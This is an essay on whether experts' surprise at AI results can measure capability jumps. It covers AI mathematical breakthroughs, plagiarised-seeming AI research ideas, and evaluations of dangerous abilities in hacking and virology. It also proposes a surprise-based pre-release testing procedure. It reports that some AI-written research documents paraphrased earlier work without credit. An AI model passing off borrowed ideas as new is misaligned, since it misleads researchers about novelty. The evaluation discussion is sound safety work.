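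Some of the most important milestones have no series of earlier scores to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution is correct, the median was nearly three decades too late, but without an earlier trend for comparison, that error doesn't measure how much of the advance was sudden.

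## Scientists' and mathematicians' surprise at AI results

People can seldom predict a mathematical breakthrough by extrapolating from earlier scores, but mathematicians can check it more thoroughly than almost any other kind of result. A correct proof settles whether a theorem is true, however surprising it is. To judge the system that produced the proof, people also need to know whether the theorem was new and how hard it was to find. Experts' reactions have been a much less reliable guide to those questions.

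### Claude's cycles

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who writes *The Art of Computer Programming*, had spent several weeks on an open problem when he heard in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved it. Knuth opens *Claude's Cycles* (2026) with "Shock! Shock!" and admits that he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

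In the problem, each point in an m × m × m cube has one-way links to the next point in each of three directions, and links that leave one face re-enter at the opposite face. The task is to find a rule, valid for every m above 2, that divides all the links into three loops that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had an answer for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found answers by computer for every m from 4 to 16, so Knuth already thought it highly likely that answers existed for all sizes. But he was shocked that a program had found a general rule.

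Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words. About an hour later, its 31st attempt produced a program that gave correct loops for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the program on every odd m up to 101, and Knuth then proved that the rule works for all odd m. Kim Morrison translated his proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The proof shows that the rule is right but not how hard it was to find. Knuth calculated that exactly 760 rules of the same simple kind work for all odd m, so Claude needed to find only one of many. Claude also needed help: Stappers had to restart it after errors and kept reminding it to record its progress. When he asked it to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could not run its own search programs correctly. Within days, people using OpenAI's models had a rule for even m from 8 upwards and a proof that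 it works.

Knuth's surprise was therefore a response to a real result. But nobody in his account gave the problem to an older model, so we can't tell from this episode when AI systems became able to solve it. He may have been surprised partly because his opinion of generative AI was already out of date.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, by placing the points in a suitably scaled square grid. This grows only slightly faster than n, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ greater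 than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

Sawin was one of nine mathematicians who checked the proof and wrote a companion paper about it. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. But Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had not come across the problem before, so their admiration for the proof does not show whether the answer was unexpected.

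Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, was surprised by how soon the result came. On 16 April he had included this problem in a list of the top ten. He believed that AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of them, but he did not expect it to happen a month later.

Gowers first misheard the news, so his reactions to a proof and a disproof can be compared. After a video call he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening adjusting his view of the world. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, and if AI could produce one, it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned the model had disproved the conjecture, "which came as a big relief". He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he does not say this is what happened.

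Gowers had thought the conjecture was probably true, so a disproof was the more surprising mathematical result. But a proof would have changed his view of AI more than a disproof. Surprisal calculated from his beliefs about geometry would therefore have ranked the two outcomes in the wrong order as evidence of what AI could do.

Bloom's surprise also fell slightly when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that the construction was, with hindsight, a natural though difficult extension of Erdős's grid. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Mark Sellke as saying that what the model did was "totally different" from the grid. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who heard only Sellke's would probably be more surprised.

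### Why mathematicians had missed it

The points in Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems of this kind, called number fields. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to take more and more points from one such field. Sawin shows that this gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field, so trying it would not suggest that changing the field could help. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used a sequence of increasingly complicated fields.

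Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of using such a sequence, but found it daunting because the many ways to set it up often fail. He also warns that people are tempted to call a finished proof obvious, which is the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured.

Bloom argues that finding the counterexample required a good mathematician who was spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove what Erdős believed, willing to explore other number fields, and familiar with the right part of number theory. Few people met all these conditions. Wood thinks the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together for as long as they spent studying the model's proof. But they had no particular reason to look. If she is right, part of the model's advantage was that it looked for a counterexample. Shankar,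 who read a record of the model's reasoning, reports that it spent most of its effort on building one.

Gowers's research group has been working on a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose that experts could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving a hint that is k bits long. Without the hint, they could try every possible hint of that length, so the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

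Gowers points out that the hint "look for a counterexample" was worth more than one bit, because most experts thought a counterexample unlikely. It would have been worth one bit if they had thought a proof and a counterexample equally likely, but for an expert who gave a counterexample a probability of 5%, the hint had a surprisal of 4.3 bits. His impression is that all the necessary hints together would still be fairly short, and shorter than those for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which largely settled a related problem of Erdős's. So the disproof could surprise a whole field because of one widely shared wrong belief, without requiring a long series of new ideas.

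The achievement is still significant. Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, and he wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He based this judgement on the importance of the problem and the quality of the argument, both of which he could assess without considering how surprised anyone was.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

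The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move every point of a space according to polynomial formulas. The conjecture is that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole, and so never sends two different points to the same place. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Monash Lens took the title of *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* from his casual post. He had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5, after a question from the mathematician Akhil Mathew.

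The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which a reader with the formula can confirm on a pocket calculator. Confirming that the map is reversible near every point takes one longer calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

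In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao used a count of coefficients to explain why the formula looked like a "massive miracle". For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, but the three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 altogether. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map by luck.

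Other people then found a geometric explanation that made the formula seem much less miraculous, and Tao rewrote it in simpler terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. With a suitable restriction on the pairs, this multiplication becomes a map of three-dimensional space with the required properties. Tao still had no completely satisfying geometric explanation for one step. The explanation also came after the discovery and does not show how easy the formula was to find.

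It is also unclear what most mathematicians had expected. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude this a couple of days after the announcement. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the conjecture was still open. Its knowledge was out of date, as an expert's can be. The counterexample also left the two-dimensional case open.

### The exponent that many expected to be 2

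Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations with the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2 because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

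The belief that the matrix multiplication exponent is 2 had little justification. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), people's opinions on the question depended on their sense of how the world should be. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for either side.

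OpenAI's models settled the question in two steps. In early October they showed that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. This was a large step toward 2, the exponent commonly believed to be achievable. On 24 November a 111-page paper contradicted that belief by proving that no method can do better than 9/4.

Aaronson had never shared that belief, but the second result shocked him for another reason. He had expected that proving any limit above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve. His surprise was about the difficulty of the proof, while his more confident colleagues also had to give up the answer they had expected. Aaronson's surprise is better evidence of AI capability, because a wrong guess about the exponent is unrelated to what machines can do. It is still an imperfect measure, since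 the proof may have been easier than he had supposed.

The same paper also contained an important result that drew no reaction for days. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it while reading the paper. While proving its main theorem, the model had shown that circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list itself. Researchers had tried since the 1970s to prove such a limit for a problem of this kind, and none had succeeded. OpenAI had not pointed the result out. Experts can only be surprised by results they read, and they will miss more as AI systems write more mathematics than people have time to study.

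Zamir also described the discovery's effect in numbers, which is rare. As an illustration, he said that the chance of settling P versus NP, which he had put at 1% the day before, might now be 5%. That multiplies the odds by about 5, but the Bayesian surprise is only 0.06 bits because he still considered the outcome unlikely. Before the discovery became public, Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away.

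### How quickly mathematicians adapted

In May Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions people could not easily dismiss as simpler than expected. His prediction came true within months. By late November AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and Aaronson wrote that the proof already felt like "last week's news".

Aaronson gives an even clearer example of the drifting scale. In November the computer scientist Yupan Liu posted a proof, found with help from AI, that quantum proof systems with two messages are as powerful as those with three. Aaronson thinks that in 2025 this would have been one of the best results of the year in its field, and that AI's role would have seemed strange and wonderful. Now the same result surprised him so little that he had to remind himself it had happened.

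### When the answer was already in print

In February 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, told the BBC about his test of Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. His team had spent about a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found that these pieces build their own protein shells but borrow tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The team had not published this finding. Penadés asked the co-scientist how the pieces spread between species, and two days later its top hypothesis matched the team's finding. He was so startled that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

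New Scientist then pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 about how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that the co-scientist had received this paper with the question. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already in print separately, but said the system had put them together. The missing step was that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. The question of how the same DNA came to be in so many species also narrowed the possibilities.

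The co-scientist therefore drew a correct inference that was not in the team's published work, but it started much closer to the answer than the first reports implied. Penadés's surprise depended on how much he thought the system had to work out for itself. A better test would have been to give the same paper and question to microbiologists who did not know the answer, and count how many suggested borrowing tails from other species' viruses.

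A clearer false alarm, about the Erdős problems, came in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions by searching the literature. Weil deleted the post.

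Finding forgotten papers is useful, especially when they use different terms for the same idea, but people who admired the post thought it showed a different ability. A proof checker would not have revealed their mistake, because the solutions were correct.

### Blind ratings of research ideas

In these cases the experts knew that a machine had produced the result. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how novel experts consider AI ideas when they don't know the source. The study recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Of these, 49 wrote one research idea each, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the wording would not reveal their source. Then 79 reviewers, some of whom had also written ideas, rated them from 1 to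 10.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. This gap is statistically significant but a little under half a standard deviation, which means many human ideas scored higher than many AI ones. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, the AI average for novelty rose to 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could be due to chance.

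The reviewers often disagreed. When the researchers used half of the reviews to sort ideas into better and worse, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human competition may also have been weaker than it sounds, because most of the writers thought of their idea on the spot and, on average, ranked it around the middle of their own past ideas. The AI ideas soon became repetitive. Of the 4,000 the system produced on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

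*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ideas worked. Each of 43 researchers received a randomly assigned idea, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

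The fall in novelty ratings is informative because carrying out an idea does not make it less original. Reviewers of a finished paper can see what the researchers did and compare it with earlier work, whereas a proposal can sound original because it is vague or impractical. The follow-up covered 43 projects, too few to show that human ideas are better, but it does show that experts' first impressions of novelty had favoured the AI ideas.

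Reviewers normally assume that authors have not copied their ideas, so they rarely search hard for a source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search hard for copied ideas in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. The researchers confirmed these cases with the original papers' authors. Automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch such copying because the documents expressed the ideas in new words.

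If 24% of the AI ideas in the first study were also copies, and reviewers who knew this had lowered their novelty scores to 1, the AI average would have fallen from 5.64 to roughly 4.5, below the human average. But the 24% rate may not apply to the first study, because the two studies used different sets of documents, and people repeat old ideas too. A fair comparison would require searching equally hard for the sources of human and AI ideas.

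### Checks that separate sound results from unsound ones

Formal verification is the strongest check on whether a result is true, but it covers only the exact statement written for the computer. Maier notes that the Lean version of the 9/4 exponent result does not allow division, while the paper's main theorem does. The difference hardly matters here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed over infinite number systems without changing the exponent. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof. That version assumes two older theorems, which its makers compared by hand with the published sources.

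Independent groups can then repeat the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that a fresh build of OpenAI's Lean proof for the exponent passed two separate checking programs. Several mathematicians wrote their own proofs of the earlier result that 9/4 is achievable, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that result. Results without a formal proof deserve more caution. In October OpenAI withdrew three such manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

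A literature search establishes whether a result is new. It would have prevented the false alarm of October 2025. For Knuth's problem, a search found a related paper he had missed, but the paper did not contain the solution. The unit distance disproof gave a new answer, but Wood points out that several closely related ideas were already in print and that the model's paper did not properly credit them. In her view, readers would assume that a human author who left out such references did not know the earlier work, but they cannot assume this of a model trained on much of the literature.

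Checking for contamination also means reading everything in the prompt. In the co-scientist case, the team's full finding was unpublished, but an important part of it was supplied with the question, so checking publication dates alone was not enough. The most direct check is to run the system again without the helpful document and see whether it still gives the answer. If it does not, the system may deserve credit for the last step, but not for the whole discovery.

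When checking such results, people most often leave out a count of failures. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Her co-author Daniel Litt observes that the best AI mathematics of the time came from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI found the disproof this way, while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. It then measured how often its models could solve the problem again with different amounts of computing time. Repeated runs can rule out luck on one problem, but success on a problem chosen because the model had solved it overstates how well the model does on the rest of the list.

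Estimating the model's general ability would require knowing how many problems were on the list and how many wrong proofs it confidently offered. Knuth's account comes closest to providing this information, on a small scale. It describes many of the 30 attempts before the successful one, the restarts, and the even case that Stappers eventually abandoned.

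## Surprise as a warning of dangerous capabilities

AI companies usually test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, before they release it. Safety testers have to work quickly and decide in advance what to look for, whereas mathematicians can take months to judge a surprising proof. Expert surprise could help testers even if it measures capability badly, because they would only need it to decide where to look next.

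### What fixed tests miss

A fixed test can only detect what its designers imagined. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment because a model's answer surprised Betley, not because a standard test flagged it. Specialists who watch a model work have expectations about thousands of things that nobody has turned into test questions, so they may notice something new and dangerous that every existing test would miss.

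Tests also become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI needs for AI research are getting harder to measure. Once every new model scores close to the maximum on a test, the scores can't show a jump in capability, but a specialist's reaction still might.

However, AI can become more dangerous without surprising anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, they almost triple in a year. A tester who expects this won't be surprised when it happens, even if the new model is the first that can break into a well-defended network. Testers who see every new model also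 adapt faster than other people, so they may be the first to stop being surprised.

Surprise can also come too late. If specialists discover a dangerous ability only after a model's release, other people may already be using it, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

### The fire alarm argument

Even a timely surprise works as a warning only if people act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people will not agree that advanced AI is close until it exists. He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

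Yudkowsky's explanation is that people act calm to avoid looking frightened, then take each other's calm as reassurance. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects AI to produce many signs of danger, but no shared signal that would let people react without embarrassment.

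One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to most experts two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later. This example illustrates the point, but it doesn't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember the prediction because it was wrong.

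He also argues that the first impressive things AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory therefore taught people more about chess than about progress towards general intelligence. AlphaGo seemed to him a better sign because its methods were more general, but he accepted that others could say Go was simply easier than expected. People can make the same objection to any surprising result, as mathematicians later did with the unit distance disproof.

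At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was that programs would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but the researchers had sounded much more certain when they said that general AI was decades away. Yudkowsky's question is useful because answering it requires a specific forecast rather than a vague attitude.

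Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to risks, but doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed in their seats even while a fire alarm rang. She thinks alarms work in other ways, such as by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving an instruction from an authority.

Grace also argues that societies often respond to danger without a single decisive sign. Before the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, concern spread from a few scientists worried about particular experiments, and some colleagues opposed them until the end. In her view, people should read the evidence as it accumulates and correct for the bias towards looking calm. She adds that people build fire alarms, and that anyone can commit in advance to act when a particular thing happens.

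A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, replied that natural alarms may be rare and that this may be the problem. Creating a signal that everyone recognises takes money and effort, so there won't be one unless somebody builds it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a warning about its hacking ability, and the reaction fits parts of both accounts. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. So governments responded to disputed evidence, as Grace would expect. But within a month some security specialists were calling the response overblown, so the reaction lacked the agreement an alarm is supposed to produce.

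### Virologists' forecasts and a laboratory trial

Biology has the clearest case of experts recording what they expected from a dangerous AI ability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study, reports that the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

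The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most of the study's participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already did.

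*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. This surprise came after o3's public release.

The experts had misjudged the date by at least five years, but that alone doesn't show that o3 was a capability jump. The result also wasn't a dangerous novelty in the strict sense, because researchers had built a test for this ability.

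The experts' forecasts also implied that a high score should raise the median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. A later survey suggests that this may not have happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. The median estimate was again 0.3%, although o3 had already achieved a high enough score. The comparison is rough because this was a different group answering a slightly broader question. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's score, and others may have doubted that it mattered.

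Parry and colleagues collected forecasts for a randomised trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers often use to carry genes.

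| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time AI helped less than the forecasters expected. If the groups were about equal in size, five novices succeeded without language models and four with them. Those four successes make a true success rate of 27% with the models very unlikely, but they are compatible with a rate of up to about 13%, so the models might still have helped somewhat. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

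After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

Scale Labs, however, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based biosecurity benchmarks. The same kind of system can therefore surprise experts both by doing well on written questions and by failing to help beginners in a laboratory. An expert who hears only about the written test may overestimate how much the danger has grown.

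### Jumps in the model and jumps in the score

The way researchers score a test can also cause surprise. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some tests, including arithmetic, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the small models. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a company could train a larger model and discover without warning that it has one.

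In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, and that a test gives credit only if all ten symbols are right. If the symbols are independent,

score = p¹⁰

When p rises from 50% to 80%, the score rises from 0.1% to only 11%, but it reaches 60% when p reaches 95%. Part of the curve is steep because only perfect answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models improved much more smoothly.

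A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice. If an attack on a computer needs ten steps, getting nine right won't get the attacker in, so the all-or-nothing score describes the danger better than partial credit does. Partial credit is more useful for warning, because it shows the ability growing before the first attack succeeds. Some newer cybersecurity tests give partial credit. ExploitBench, for example, counts how many of 16 levels of control a model achieves over a web browser's code.

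### Measuring Mythos against the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used that test and about fourteen others to check whether Mythos Preview was a jump in capability. It combined the scores into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

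The index mostly measures exploit development, which is turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Some commentators had seen no clear difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 in this ability. Epoch AI found this mistake understandable, because some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos and many of the first tests were too easy to separate the two models. Harder tests later showed a difference that the commentators' lack of surprise had failed to signal.

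The evidence is much weaker for finding flaws, although the thousands that Anthropic reported caused much of the alarm. In April, 21 major organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched. Giving an older model the same code and budget would show how much of the increase came from Mythos.

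A trend can also be out of date. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute had shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7. The Decoder reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

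### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Tests of hacking can't reveal a jump in some other ability, so researchers have also looked for a more general measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, reports how well 13 of the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Their predictions are measured by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower values are better.

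Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

That is a large trend residual, but people who followed OpenAI closely might not have been surprised. The LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. The company may have solved those problems and released two years of ordinary progress at once. A trend residual shows that the pace changed but not why, and gw thinks METR should have included this explanation.

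The break could also be an artefact of the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is possible. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and during the period the company changed how its models divide text into pieces, possibly without correcting the results for it.

Pretraining loss also did not reflect an earlier advance. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

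Conversely, in early 2026 the loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The argument about emergent abilities has therefore changed since 2023. All-or-nothing scoring explains many sudden jumps on particular tests, but people still can't use a smooth general measure to predict which abilities will appear when. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Some changes in pace also don't depend on a single scoring method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence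 of acceleration on three of four measures.

Even then, the choice of models affects the answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar amount only in late 2025. If so, each company accelerated once, probably when it adopted large-scale reasoning training. Someone who looks only at the best model from any company may think the whole industry accelerated twice.

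### The role of surprise in safety rules

Existing safety rules make some use of forecasts and unexpected results, but much less use of how far results differ from forecasts. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The Code also asks for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't tell companies to do anything in particular when a result falls outside their estimate.

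Company policies have had similar provisions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing. In its first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. Neither policy called for action when a forecast failed or an expert was surprised, and both companies have since revised these documents.

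Pachocki's proposal is closer to a deliberately designed warning, which would work whether or not anyone was surprised. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but warns that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica adds that, according to Anthropic, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Such a limit could also easily miss a dangerous new capability that appeared without a fall in the loss.

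### A procedure that uses surprise

A developer could combine advance forecasts, specialists' reactions and trends as follows:

1. Before testing, ask specialists and skilled forecasters for the range in which they expect each score to fall. Also ask them to rate a list of possible behaviours, including harmless ones, for how surprising each would be.
2. Show other specialists work by the new model, older models and people, without saying which is which. Have them rate separately how unexpected each piece is and how much harm it could do.
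3. Calculate the trend from earlier models, using a starting date and a choice of companies fixed in advance.
4. Decide beforehand which results will lead to further tests, who will run them, and that release must wait until they finish.
5. Whenever something triggers further tests, give the same tasks to older models to check that the ability is new. Record every result, including the unsurprising ones.

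Blind ratings keep a model's reputation from affecting how surprising its work seems. The full record would eventually give real hit and false-alarm rates. The developer would still need absolute limits on dangerous abilities, since an ability can become dangerous when everyone expects it to, and so surprise no one.

If forecasters are well calibrated, a score will exceed the top of their 90% range 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one score does so is 64%, so a trigger set at that level would send most ordinary models for further testing. Setting it at the top of a 98% range lowers that chance to 18%, but makes it easier to miss a real jump.

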